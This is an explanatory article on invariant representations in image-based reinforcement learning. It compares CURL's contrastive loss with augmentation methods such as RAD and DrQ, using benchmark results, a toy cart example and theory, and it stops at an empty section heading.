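# Learning representations that survive observation shift in reinforcement learning: contrastive methods such as CURL compared with supervised mapping

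## What is observation shift, and what would an invariant representation have to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities, called its dynamics, that depend on s and a. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones given less weight. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below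 1.

In practice, an agent rarely observes the state directly. A robot receives camera images, which depend on the state but also on the camera's position, the colour of the table and whatever is in the background. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) defines the observation as o = f(s, θ), where s is the underlying state and θ, the context, is everything else that affects the image. An observation shift is a change in θ while the states, the dynamics and the rewards stay the same. For example, a sensor may sit at a slightly different angle on each car, or a camera's calibration may drift with wear, while the driving task stays the same.

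The policy may fail anyway. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) took agents that had learned to control simulated bodies against a plain background and blended an unfamiliar video into that background. The best agents lost half their score with the video at less than a tenth of its full strength.

One remedy is a better encoder, the network φ that turns each observation into a short vector called the code. The policy acts on the code, so if the code stays the same when the background changes, the actions do too. Supervised mapping and contrastive methods such as CURL both aim for this kind of code. Contrastive methods train the encoder on pairs of images that an engineer has declared equivalent, while supervised mapping trains a network on labelled examples to output a point in a space fixed in advance, such as the positions of objects.

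### What changes and what stays the same

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual Markov decision process, a formalism in which the context can change the rewards, the dynamics, the starting states and the observations. In its example of a self-driving car, weather and light change what the camera records, a different road surface changes how the car responds to the brakes, and a new destination changes the reward. Only the first is an observation shift. An icy road calls for different driving, so an encoder that discarded information about the ice would do harm.

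Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make the separation exact. They factor the probability of a single step, with s′ for the next state, as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

Each factor is a place where a shift can enter: the state at the start of an episode, the observation mechanism, the way the hardware or software carries out the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. Robustness in one place says little about the others. In benchmark results that they reanalysed, a standard agent controlling a simulated running robot earned 5,751 in undisturbed conditions, 901 when its observations carried random noise, and 3,790 when its actions carried noise of the same nominal size. (Equal noise levels need not be equally severe disturbances, so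 this isn't a clean ranking.)

How the taxonomy classifies a change in an image depends on what the state includes. Wibowo and colleagues include the whole visible scene, so they classify a new static background or object colour as a shift in the starting state, a moving video background as a shift in the dynamics, and only a change of camera as a shift in the observation mechanism. This is consistent, but it mixes features that matter to the task with features that don't. If the scenery is assigned to θ instead, all three count as observation shifts, provided the scenery affects neither the reward nor the motion of anything that affects the reward. With a video background, θ changes from frame to frame.

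The vocabulary is no more settled in current benchmarks. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library released in October 2026, covers 17 robust algorithms and 273 perturbation settings. In it, "observation shift" means sensor noise, missing readings and deliberate attacks on the input, while "semantic shift" covers changes of camera, colour and lighting, together with moved goals and objects. Changes to the image still hurt performance, whatever they are called. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements) to put a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they measured, but 33% under the strongest image blur. The amount of pixel change was a poor guide to the drop in performance, since a brightness change that altered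 the frames about seven times as much as the blur had almost no effect.

### Invariance and sufficiency

The first demand on the encoder is invariance. For every state s and any two contexts θ₁ and θ₂,

φ(f(s, θ₁)) = φ(f(s, θ₂)).

Mahajan and Zhang call a version of this "inter-context consistency". Their version is somewhat easier to satisfy because their encoder receives θ as a second input, whereas an agent facing a new background usually has only the image.

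Invariance alone is not enough, since an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly invariant. The code must also be sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything needed to act well. At a minimum, two states with no best action in common must get different codes, whatever their contexts. The constant encoder fails this requirement because a policy that uses only its output must behave identically in every state.

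Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, train an encoder to give an altered image nearly the same code as the original. They acknowledge that this loss does not explicitly rule out an encoder that always outputs zero, and they rely on two other features of the training to prevent it. The target codes come from a slowly updated copy of the network, which makes that solution unstable. The same encoder must also serve the reinforcement learning objective, which a constant code would ruin.

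A toy example makes the two demands easy to check. A cart sits on a track with four positions, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, in front of one of four backgrounds: a grey wall, bricks, a forest or a beach. The agent can push the cart left, push it right or stay, and a push against the end of the track leaves the cart where it is. Each step that begins with the cart at position 3 earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The background affects neither the cart's movement nor the reward. Here s is the position and θ is the background, so there are 16 possible images.

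The best policy pushes right from positions 1 and 2, stays at 3 and pushes left from 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns a return of 10 from position 3, 9 from positions 2 and 4, and 8.1 from position 1, an average of about 9.0. An agent that has a constant code and always stays put earns 10 from position 3 and 0 from the others, an average of 2.5.

| What the code records | Distinct codes | Invariant to background? | Sufficient for acting? |
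|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 1 | Yes | No |
| Background only | 4 | No | No |
| The whole image | 16 | No | Yes |
| Position only | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Best action only | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The whole image passes the sufficiency test in principle, but there is no reason to expect a policy trained only in front of the grey wall to act sensibly on the codes for bricks. The last row is the most compact choice for acting, but it gives positions 1 and 2 the same code even though their returns differ. Many agents that learn from images also train a critic, a second network that predicts returns from the code, and the critic would need different codes for those two positions. A code that recorded only the return would not be enough for choosing actions, because positions 2 and 4 both have a return of 9 but require opposite pushes. How much information an encoder can discard therefore depends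 on how the rest of the agent uses the code.

### The block assumption

An encoder can meet both demands only if no image could have come from two different states. The usual form of this condition comes from *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019), which defines a block Markov decision process as one in which each observation uniquely determines the state that produced it. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one per state. For the cart, there are four blocks of four images each, and a perfect decoder can map every image to its position. This decoder is an encoder that meets both demands, since its output is the same within each block and different across blocks.

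Now suppose θ can also mirror the camera, and the wall is plain grey. The mirrored image of the cart at position 1 is then the same picture, I, as the ordinary image of the cart at position 4. An invariant encoder must give I the same code as the ordinary image of position 1. Positions 1 and 4 therefore get the same code, although the cart needs a push to the right at one and to the left at the other. No encoder of single images can be invariant here and still distinguish the two positions, however much data or capacity it has.

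When the block assumption fails, the problem becomes partially observable and the agent generally needs a history of observations. Wibowo and colleagues discuss a similar mirrored camera and note that the agent's own movements can reveal the change. If the agent pushes right and sees the cart move left, it can tell that the image is mirrored. Image-based agents already use a short history by stacking a few consecutive frames, because a single frame does not show velocity.

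Du and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks severe, but point out that efficient learning requires it if the reward may depend on the hidden state in arbitrary ways. With it, and under some further conditions, the amount of experience their algorithm needs grows with the number of hidden states and the complexity of the class of decoders, but does not explicitly depend on the number of possible images. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions relaxed versions, in which the observations from two states may overlap as long as they remain statistically distinguishable. Mahajan and Zhang need the assumption to hold across contexts as well as within one. Without it, they say, one observation could come from states with very different values, and any guarantee that similar codes mean similar values can fail. They consider the assumption realistic for solid objects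 viewed from different angles, which seems right as long as nothing blocks the view.

The assumption guarantees that a good encoder exists, but whether training can find it depends on which images the agent learns from. The two main test beds differ sharply in the training images they provide.

### Two test beds, two different problems

Both modify the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The camera, lighting and background never vary in the original suite. Stone and colleagues observe that every change in the image therefore reflects a change in something relevant to the task, so the suite cannot measure whether an agent ignores irrelevant changes.

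In Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB), the agent trains for 500,000 steps in one fixed, clean scene and then faces four kinds of unfamiliar images with no further training (a zero-shot test). Two of the test sets, color_easy and color_hard, randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the body the agent controls. In video_easy a natural video replaces the sky behind the scene, and in video_hard it replaces the entire background.

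In the main experiments of the Distracting Control Suite, the agent trains with distractors present, unlike in the separate blending experiment described earlier, where training was clean. Stone and colleagues vary the camera pose, the colours of all objects and the background video, each on a difficulty scale, without changing the physics. The distractors can stay constant within an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame. The easy setting uses four background videos, with camera and colour changes at a tenth of full scale. The medium setting uses eight videos, with those changes at a fifth. For backgrounds, they also test the agent on 30 videos held out from training. As a lower baseline, they include a blind agent whose camera faces backwards, which approximates a constant encoder.

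Training with distractors does not solve the problem. Agents that used random crops of their images, the strongest in the comparison, averaged above 800 points in the clean scene but roughly 100 in the medium setting with moving distractors, barely more than the blind agent. Adding training videos raised the score on held-out videos only up to a point. Still, an agent in this suite gets evidence that the background is irrelevant, because backgrounds change during training while the rewards for a given position and action stay the same.

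In DMControl-GB the agent has no such evidence. Suppose the cart agent trains only in front of the grey wall and learns to encode position perfectly on those four images. It has never seen the other twelve. If each of them can receive any one of the four position codes, there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, ways to complete the encoder. All of them give the same return in training, but only one is invariant. If the agent had trained on three backgrounds, with only the beach held out, 4⁴ = 256 completions would remain. A real network's architecture makes some completions more likely than others, but the training reward does not distinguish between them.

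An agent can learn to rely on the wrong features when something in the training scene happens to track the state. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog attended to the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which advance as the character does. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, average scores on unseen levels rose by about 10%. They also analysed a linear control problem in which part of each observation is stable across levels and part is specific to one level. With a single training level, infinitely many policies are optimal, each dividing its weight differently between the two parts. They proved that, in the one-step version, gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part, so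 there is always a gap between training and test performance.

Shadows in DMControl-GB seem to mislead agents as the scoreboard does. Hansen and Wang report that their baseline agents tended to rely on shadows, which may be absent from a test image. The cart agent in front of its grey wall never learned what to do with bricks, whereas the reward encouraged agents that relied on shadows to treat an irrelevant feature as important.

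Kirk and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions about how contexts relate, it is easy to construct problems in which generalising to new contexts is impossible. When the training scene is clean, the designer has to supply the assumption that colours and backgrounds don't matter, by building it into altered copies of the training images, into labels, or into the network before training starts.

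## How does CURL learn a representation from pairs of images?

CURL takes the first of these routes, training on altered copies. It assumes only that the exact position of the picture within the frame doesn't matter, so two crops of the same image should get matching codes. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) designed CURL to help agents learn from images with less experience, rather than to handle observation shift. At the time, agents that learned from images needed far more experience than agents that received the simulator's state (joint angles, velocities and so on) as a list of numbers. If the images contain the same information, a good enough encoder should let an agent learn from them about as fast. Srinivas and colleagues therefore gave the encoder a second training signal, one that doesn't depend on reward.

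CURL is an addition to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. For continuous control, Srinivas and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy, called the actor, and a critic. The critic is a Q-function, Q(o, a), which estimates the return the agent will get if it observes o, takes action a and then follows its policy. For Atari games, they added it to a version of Rainbow, which learns a Q-function and picks the action with the highest value.

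### One training step

With SAC, a single training step goes as follows.

1. Draw 512 observations at random from the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. Each observation is a stack of three consecutive frames of 100×100 pixels.
2. Cut an 84×84 window out of each stack at a random position, then cut a second window out of the same stack at another random position. The first crop is the query and the second is the key.
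3. Pass the query crops through the encoder, which turns each into a code q of 50 numbers. Pass the key crops through a second network of the same design, the key encoder, to get codes k.
4. Score every query against every key with the bilinear product qᵀWk, where W is a 50×50 matrix that training adjusts along with the encoder.
5. Compute the InfoNCE loss. For each query, the key from the same stack is the positive and the other 511 keys are the negatives. Adjust the encoder and W to lower the loss, but leave the key encoder alone.
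6. Move the key encoder's weights θₖ a little towards the encoder's weights θ_q: θₖ ← 0.95 θₖ + 0.05 θ_q.

All three frames of a stack are cropped with the same window. If each frame had its own window, a motionless object would seem to move, and the stack would no longer show how fast anything was moving.

CURL trains the encoder with both the contrastive loss and SAC's critic loss, weighted equally. SAC also learns from the query crops, and the error in the critic's predictions sends gradients back through the same encoder. The code must therefore identify which stack a crop came from and also let the critic predict returns.

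The key encoder's weights are a moving average of the query encoder's recent weights. If the query encoder stopped changing, the gap between the two would halve about every 14 updates. Srinivas and colleagues took the moving average from momentum contrast (MoCo), a method for learning from unlabelled photographs. It added little complexity, because SAC already keeps a slowly updated copy of its critic for stability. On one task, making a simulated cheetah run, the moving average did better than a single encoder for both queries and keys. The bilinear product also did better than cosine similarity, which was then usual in computer vision.

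### The InfoNCE loss

For one query q with positive k₊ and negatives k₁, …, k_N, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / ( exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ) ].

(Srinivas and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their code minimises this version.) The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier would give to the positive when picking the right key out of N + 1 candidates. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls to zero.

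Suppose the positive has a score of 2 and two negatives have scores of 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The positive's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. If the positive's score rises to 4 and the negatives' scores don't change, the loss drops to 0.07. If the positive has a score of 0 and the negatives have scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 2.41.

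The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's score is the probability that the classifier assigns to that negative, here 0.24 for one and 0.09 for the other. For the positive, it is the probability minus 1, or −0.33. Gradient descent therefore raises the positive's score and lowers both negatives' scores, with a stronger push on the negative that has the higher probability.

The negatives also keep the encoder from giving every image the same code. If it did, all 512 keys would get the same score, the positive's probability would be 1/512, and the loss would stay at log 512, about 6.24. Hansen and Wang's loss has no negatives, so it lacks this safeguard. But InfoNCE only rewards telling images apart. It treats every other stack in the batch as a negative, whether or not that stack differs in any way that matters to the task.

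### What the original experiments measured

Srinivas and colleagues measured how fast agents learn by recording their scores after 100,000 and 500,000 simulator steps on the DeepMind Control Suite, where an episode's score can reach 1,000. They mainly compared CURL with Dreamer, a 2019 method that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences. They used SAC with direct access to the simulator's state as an approximate upper bound.

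| Task | CURL, 100,000 steps | Dreamer, 100,000 steps | SAC from state, 100,000 steps | CURL, 500,000 steps | SAC from state, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 767 | 341 | 811 | 926 | 923 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 582 | 326 | 835 | 841 | 848 |
| Reacher, easy | 538 | 314 | 746 | 929 | 923 |
| Cheetah, run | 299 | 235 | 616 | 518 | 795 |
| Walker, walk | 403 | 277 | 891 | 902 | 948 |
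| Ball in cup, catch | 769 | 246 | 746 | 959 | 974 |

At 100,000 steps, CURL's median score was 560 and Dreamer's was about 296, a ratio that gives the paper's headline figure of 1.9 times. SAC trained from state was still well ahead of CURL, with a median of about 779. By 500,000 steps their medians were almost equal, at 914 for CURL and 923 for SAC from state, though SAC from state still scored much higher on the cheetah task.

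Srinivas and colleagues also ran CURL beside state-based SAC on a wider set of 16 tasks. CURL learned about as fast on most of them and fell behind on the harder ones. To find out why, they trained a separate network to predict the simulator's state from three-frame stacks. Its errors were small on the tasks where CURL kept up, larger for the cheetah and the walker, and largest for tasks such as the humanoid, where no image-based agent of the time made any progress. They suggest that three frames may simply not contain enough information about the state, which would be a failure of sufficiency that no loss could repair. (The states of the harder tasks may also just be harder to predict, so the correlation doesn't settle it.)

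The gains on Atari were smaller. Srinivas and colleagues gave the agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games, roughly two hours of play, and scaled the scores so that random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%. CURL's median score was 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for the same Rainbow variant without CURL and 14.4% for SimPLe, which learns a model of the game. CURL beat the plain Rainbow variant on 19 of the 26 games. SimPLe had a higher mean score than CURL, 44.3% against 38.1%.

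None of these experiments tested observation shift. The test images differed from the training images only in being cropped at the center instead of at random. Other researchers later tested CURL under shift, and it did much worse than in these clean scenes.

Two ablations (experiments that remove or alter one part of a method) show what the contrastive loss contributed to the encoder. In the first, Srinivas and colleagues contrasted single frames instead of stacks of frames. Performance fell on most tasks, apparently because stacks make the encoder represent movement, which matters for a walker that has to keep its balance. The exceptions were the reacher and the ball in the cup.

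In the second, they blocked the critic's gradients from reaching the convolutional layers, the part of the encoder that processes the image. Only the contrastive loss trained those layers, so reward had no influence on them. Most tasks still reached near-optimal scores, though the cheetah did significantly worse. In clean scenes, features learned without reward were usually good enough to control the body.

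### The loss or the crops?

CURL adds a contrastive loss to plain SAC and trains the actor and critic on randomly cropped images. Either change could explain the faster learning. In a later version of their paper, Srinivas and colleagues tested the effect of the contrastive loss by using the crops only for that loss and training SAC on the uncropped images. At 500,000 steps, this agent scored on average twice as much as plain SAC, with a median of 1.7 times as much. Scores on most tasks improved further when SAC was also trained on the crops. Their ablations did not include SAC trained on the crops without the contrastive loss.

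Two papers from April 2020 supplied it. The first, *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), came from a team that included all three of CURL's inventors. It presented RAD, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and alters only the images in each training batch. The team tried ten alterations, including crops, rotations, colour changes and small blacked-out patches. RAD beat CURL's published scores on all six main tasks, at both 100,000 and 500,000 steps. At 100,000 steps, it scored 826 on the reacher task, compared with CURL's 538, and 447 on the cheetah task, compared with 299.

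However, RAD had also changed the augmentation. On five of the six tasks it used random translation, which places the whole 100×100 picture at a random position inside a 108×108 black frame. A crop both moves the picture and hides its edges. Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately and found that moving the picture produced the gain, while hiding the edges did little. In some tasks, a frame only two pixels larger than the picture was enough.

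In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) give evidence that such small shifts help by reducing overfitting. They trained SAC with five encoders, with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Without augmentation, the larger encoders performed worse, a sign that they were overfitting to the limited experience available. With random shifts of up to four pixels, all five performed better than before and about equally well.

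Their method, DrQ (for data-regularized Q), adds some averaging to those shifts. It rests on the premise that a small shift f(o, ν), where ν is the size and direction of the shift, leaves the true Q-value of every action unchanged. A critic normally learns to predict a target made of the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation o′. DrQ averages that value over K shifted copies:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(f(o′, νₖ), aₖ),

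where the policy chooses each action aₖ from the corresponding shifted copy. (SAC also adds a term that encourages varied actions, which this formula leaves out.) The critic then learns to predict the same target y from M shifted copies of the current observation. Averaging makes the target less noisy, and the shared target trains the critic to give all the copies the same value. Kostrikov and colleagues used K = M = 2. With K = M = 1 the method becomes RAD, apart from the choice of augmentation and other settings.

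DrQ outscored CURL on all six tasks at 100,000 steps, with the widest gap on the walker task, 612 to 344. DrQ also had the higher median on the Atari benchmark. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that auxiliary losses in general are unrelated to the task and so cannot guarantee a representation that suits the policy. DrQ still encourages invariance to shifts, but through the values the critic outputs rather than by comparing two codes directly.

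### A controlled comparison

Neither paper isolated the effect of the contrastive loss, because both used different augmentations from CURL's. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) came much closer in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They removed the contrastive loss from CURL's published code but kept the crop from 100×100 to 84×84, the network and the batch size of 512. They ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps on the same six tasks. The table gives the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs.

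| Task | SAC, no crops | SAC with crops | CURL | RAD | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 71 | 541 | 730 | 880 | 915 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 225 | 563 | 472 | 786 | 692 |
| Cheetah, run | 121 | 172 | 215 | 388 | 360 |
| Finger, spin | 239 | 725 | 718 | 910 | 936 |
| Reacher, easy | 205 | 654 | 570 | 509 | 714 |
| Walker, walk | 100 | 422 | 443 | 522 | 524 |
| Average of the six | 160 | 513 | 524 | 666 | 690 |

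Crops alone raised the average score from 160 to 513, and the contrastive loss added another 11 points. The loss raised scores on three tasks and lowered them on three, and the scores of individual runs typically varied by far more than 11 points. Li and colleagues also give each agent a relative score, which is the number of standard deviations the agent lies above or below the average method on each task, summed over the tasks. SAC with crops had a relative score of 0.99, CURL 1.13, RAD 5.31 and DrQ 6.03.

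The contrastive loss can still help. In Srinivas and colleagues' ablation, it doubled plain SAC's average score when SAC itself trained on uncropped images. The most likely explanation for both results is that either the loss or the crops can train the encoder to ignore small shifts of the picture, so the loss adds little once SAC trains on cropped images. The two experiments used different batch sizes and training lengths, so this explanation is an inference rather than a direct measurement.

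How the images were cropped affected scores more than whether the contrastive loss was used. When Li and colleagues cropped from 88×88 images instead of 100×100, which allows much smaller shifts, the score of SAC without the contrastive loss rose from 172 to 355 on the cheetah task and fell from 422 to 192 on the walker task. Adding the contrastive loss had changed those two scores by 43 and 21 points.

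Li and colleagues tested many other self-supervised losses, which need no human labels. Of 19 agents with such a loss, 11 failed to beat SAC with crops, and none of the agents with hand-chosen losses beat RAD or DrQ. But some agents using the same crop scored far higher than crops alone, which had a relative score of 0.99. DINO, which trains the encoder to represent two views of an image similarly without using negatives, scored 3.96, and a loss that predicts the reward scored 3.83. So the evidence against CURL's loss is stronger than the evidence against auxiliary losses in general, which mostly lost to agents with better-tuned augmentation.

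They also used an evolutionary search to choose the crop size and a weighted mixture of six losses. The first search, on the cheetah task, gave CURL's loss a weight of zero. A later search across all six tasks gave it a weight of about 0.005, and the resulting agent had a relative score of 5.50, slightly above RAD and below DrQ. This search used far more computing power than an ordinary training run but did not find a mixture that beat careful shifting of the images.

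### Where the pattern breaks

The benefit of crops did not carry over to Atari. Li and colleagues tested seven games with 20 runs per agent. The plain Rainbow variant had a relative score of 2.07, which fell to −2.22 with crops. CURL, which in this set-up uses crops only for the contrastive loss and trains the Q-function on the original images, scored −0.52, so the contrastive loss did less harm than the crops but did not help overall. Srinivas and colleagues had reported that CURL beat the plain variant on all seven games. In the new runs it was ahead on four, and on Battle Zone it scored 5,100 against the plain variant's 14,840. The best agent on Atari used an autoencoder, which trains the encoder by reconstructing the image from the code, although this approach had been mediocre on the control tasks.

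Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to reach for a cube, using images from two fixed cameras. Without augmentation, the arm never learned an effective policy. SAC with plain crops did best, ahead of CURL, DrQ and the agent from the evolutionary search.

In a reply to RAD and DrQ added to their paper, Srinivas and colleagues accept that an agent with plentiful rewards will probably learn faster without the contrastive loss, because RAD and DrQ optimise only what the evaluation measures. They argue that CURL's advantage is that its loss needs no reward, so it can train an encoder before any task exists, or one encoder for several tasks. Their ablation with the blocked gradients partly supports this, although the agent in that experiment still collected its images while learning a rewarded task.

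Li and colleagues also tested pretraining. They trained the encoder with CURL's loss alone on 100,000 steps of stored experience, then trained an agent on cropped images for another 100,000 steps. This agent beat one that started from scratch on five of the six tasks, including cartpole, where it scored 705 against 563. On the cartpole, cheetah and ball-in-cup tasks, stored experience from a random policy worked about as well as experience from a trained agent. But an agent trained with cropped images and rewards for all 200,000 steps did better than the pretrained one on every task, and reached 851 on cartpole. Pretraining with the contrastive loss is therefore useful if the first 100,000 steps come without rewards, but an agent that has rewards throughout does better to learn from them.

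Later work still uses RAD as a baseline, but not always with random crops. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark in which agents solve sliding-tile puzzles from images, converting the image to greyscale and shuffling its colour channels did best in preliminary experiments. Laskin and colleagues had already found that the best augmentation depended on the test. They trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game, using half of its visual themes, then tested them on 1,000 levels whose backgrounds, floors and characters came from the other half. Random crops, which had worked best for learning to walk in a clean scene, helped less here than augmentations that changed the colours.

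## Which invariances do the chosen pairs produce, and which do they miss?

Crops and colour changes teach an encoder different invariances because they vary different features within a positive pair. If two images must get similar codes and differ only in colour, the encoder has to ignore colour. Because of the negatives, the loss also falls whenever the encoder records a feature that the query shares with its positive but not with most of the negatives, whether or not that feature matters to the task. Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe the choice of pairs as a way to specify which invariances a code should have. CURL's pairs train the encoder to ignore small shifts of the image and keep anything else that distinguishes one stack of frames from another.

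### Alignment and uniformity

The two incentives separate cleanly when there are very many negatives, as Wang and Isola (2020) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They consider codes scaled to length 1, so that every code is a point on a sphere, and they score two codes by their dot product divided by a constant τ, the temperature. As the number of negatives M grows, the InfoNCE loss minus log M approaches

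−(1/τ) · E[ φ(x)ᵀφ(x⁺) ] + E[ log E[ exp( φ(x)ᵀφ(x⁻) / τ ) ] ],

where x and x⁺ form a positive pair, x⁻ is a random image and E denotes an average (the inner one is over x⁻). The left-hand term is lowest exactly when both members of every positive pair get the same code, a property that Wang and Isola call alignment. The right-hand term is lowest when the codes are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity.

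Alignment trains the encoder to have the invariance the engineer chose. Uniformity is much less selective, because an encoder can spread its representations over the sphere only by preserving many differences between images, and differences in the wall behind a robot serve this purpose as well as differences in the robot's arm.

The theorem describes an ideal that no encoder can reach with a finite set of training images. Perfect alignment puts all the augmented copies of an image at one point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere evenly, as perfect uniformity requires. CURL also doesn't scale its codes to length 1, so the theorem covers a similar loss rather than CURL's own. Still, when Wang and Isola trained encoders only on measures of alignment and uniformity, the encoders did as well as contrastively trained ones or better on standard vision and language tasks.

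### What the loss rewards in the cart example

The cart from the toy example shows how little the loss depends on position. Suppose the positive pair is two crops of one of its 16 images, both mild enough to leave the position recognisable. Both crops show the same background. The 16 negatives are random draws from the 16 images.

Suppose the encoder gives two images a high score if their codes match and a very low score otherwise. If n of the negatives have the same code as the query, the positive ties with them, so its probability is 1/(1 + n) and the loss is log(1 + n). A code that records only position, or only the background, matches a quarter of the negatives, so n is about 4.

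| What the code records | Negatives that match, on average | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 16 | log 17 = 2.83 |
| Best action only | 8 if the best push is right, otherwise 4 | 1.90 |
| Background only | 4 | log 5 = 1.61 |
| Position only | 4 | log 5 = 1.61 |
| Position and background | 1 | log 2 = 0.69 |

(These losses use the expected number of matches. Averaging over the actual, random number gives 1.54 instead of 1.61 and 0.58 instead of 0.69, and doesn't change the order.)

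The loss is the same whether the code records only position, which is all the cart needs, or only the background, which is useless to it. The loss is higher for a code that records only the best action, though this is the most compact code sufficient for acting. A code that records everything has the lowest loss. It is sufficient for acting but not invariant to the background.

Suppose the augmentation also repaints the background of each crop at random, which changes the pairs but not the formula for the loss. The background then doesn't help identify the positive, so a code that records only the background has a loss of 2.83, the same as a constant code. A code that records position still has a loss of 1.61, and no code can do better, because position is all that the two crops share.

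In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) generalise this principle. The two members of a pair should share all the information the task requires and as little else as possible. If they share less, the code loses something useful, and if they share more, it carries irrelevant detail that can hurt generalisation. In the cart example, two plain crops share 2 bits for position and 2 for background, and repainting leaves only the 2 bits for position.

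Tian and colleagues tested the idea on photographs. They cut two 64×64 patches from one image, varied the distance between them, and measured how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the resulting codes. Accuracy rose as the patches moved apart, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. But the best pairs depend on the task. An encoder trained to ignore the time of day is useless for telling it, and nothing in a set of unlabelled images shows whether the engineer wants that information kept or discarded.

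### Content and style

Under stronger assumptions, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves exactly what the encoder keeps. It divides the hidden variables behind an image into content, which the augmentations never change, and style, which they may change. If an encoder gives both members of each pair the same code and spreads the distribution of codes out as much as possible, its code contains all of the content and none of the style, up to an invertible relabelling. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are many negatives.

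The proof assumes unlimited data and continuous hidden variables. It also assumes that the image completely determines these variables, which is similar to the block assumption. Every style variable must change in some pairs, and the code must have exactly as many dimensions as the content. The proof allows style to depend on content, which earlier proofs of this kind had usually ruled out.

In this theorem, "content" means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it matters to the task. If no augmentation changes the background, then the background is content, and the theorem guarantees that the ideal encoder keeps it. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) likewise point out in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* that choosing augmentations implicitly defines what counts as style.

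Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the effects of common augmentations by training encoders with InfoNCE on rendered images of seven kinds of object, lit by a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. They then tried to recover each hidden variable from the code. The table gives accuracy for the kind of object and R² for the other variables, where an R² of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means none.

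| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the code recorded almost nothing but the background's colour, and accuracy was 0.14, which is chance level for seven kinds of object. With colour distortion added, the pairs no longer shared the background's hue, and accuracy rose to 1.00. These crops also resized and flipped the image, which made them much harsher than CURL's, so CURL shouldn't be expected to lose as much information about an object's position. But CURL's crops also leave the background's colour unchanged.

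### Variation that the engineer did not list

An engineer who notices the problem with the background can add colour distortion. A change of camera angle is harder to add because no simple edit of a finished picture reproduces it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared rotating the object inside the scene and rendering it again with rotating the finished picture by a multiple of 90 degrees. With the object rotated, the kind of object could be predicted from the code with an accuracy of 1.00. With the picture rotated, accuracy was 0.33, and R² for the object's position fell from 0.53 to 0.17. Rotating a picture moves everything in it, including the object and the light. They conclude that it can be difficult to design edits that leave a specific hidden variable unchanged.

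So the engineer has to predict the shift and find an image edit that imitates it without changing anything else. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that such augmentations are heuristic and specific to one domain, which partly defeats the purpose of a general learning method.

### Augmentations that erase what matters

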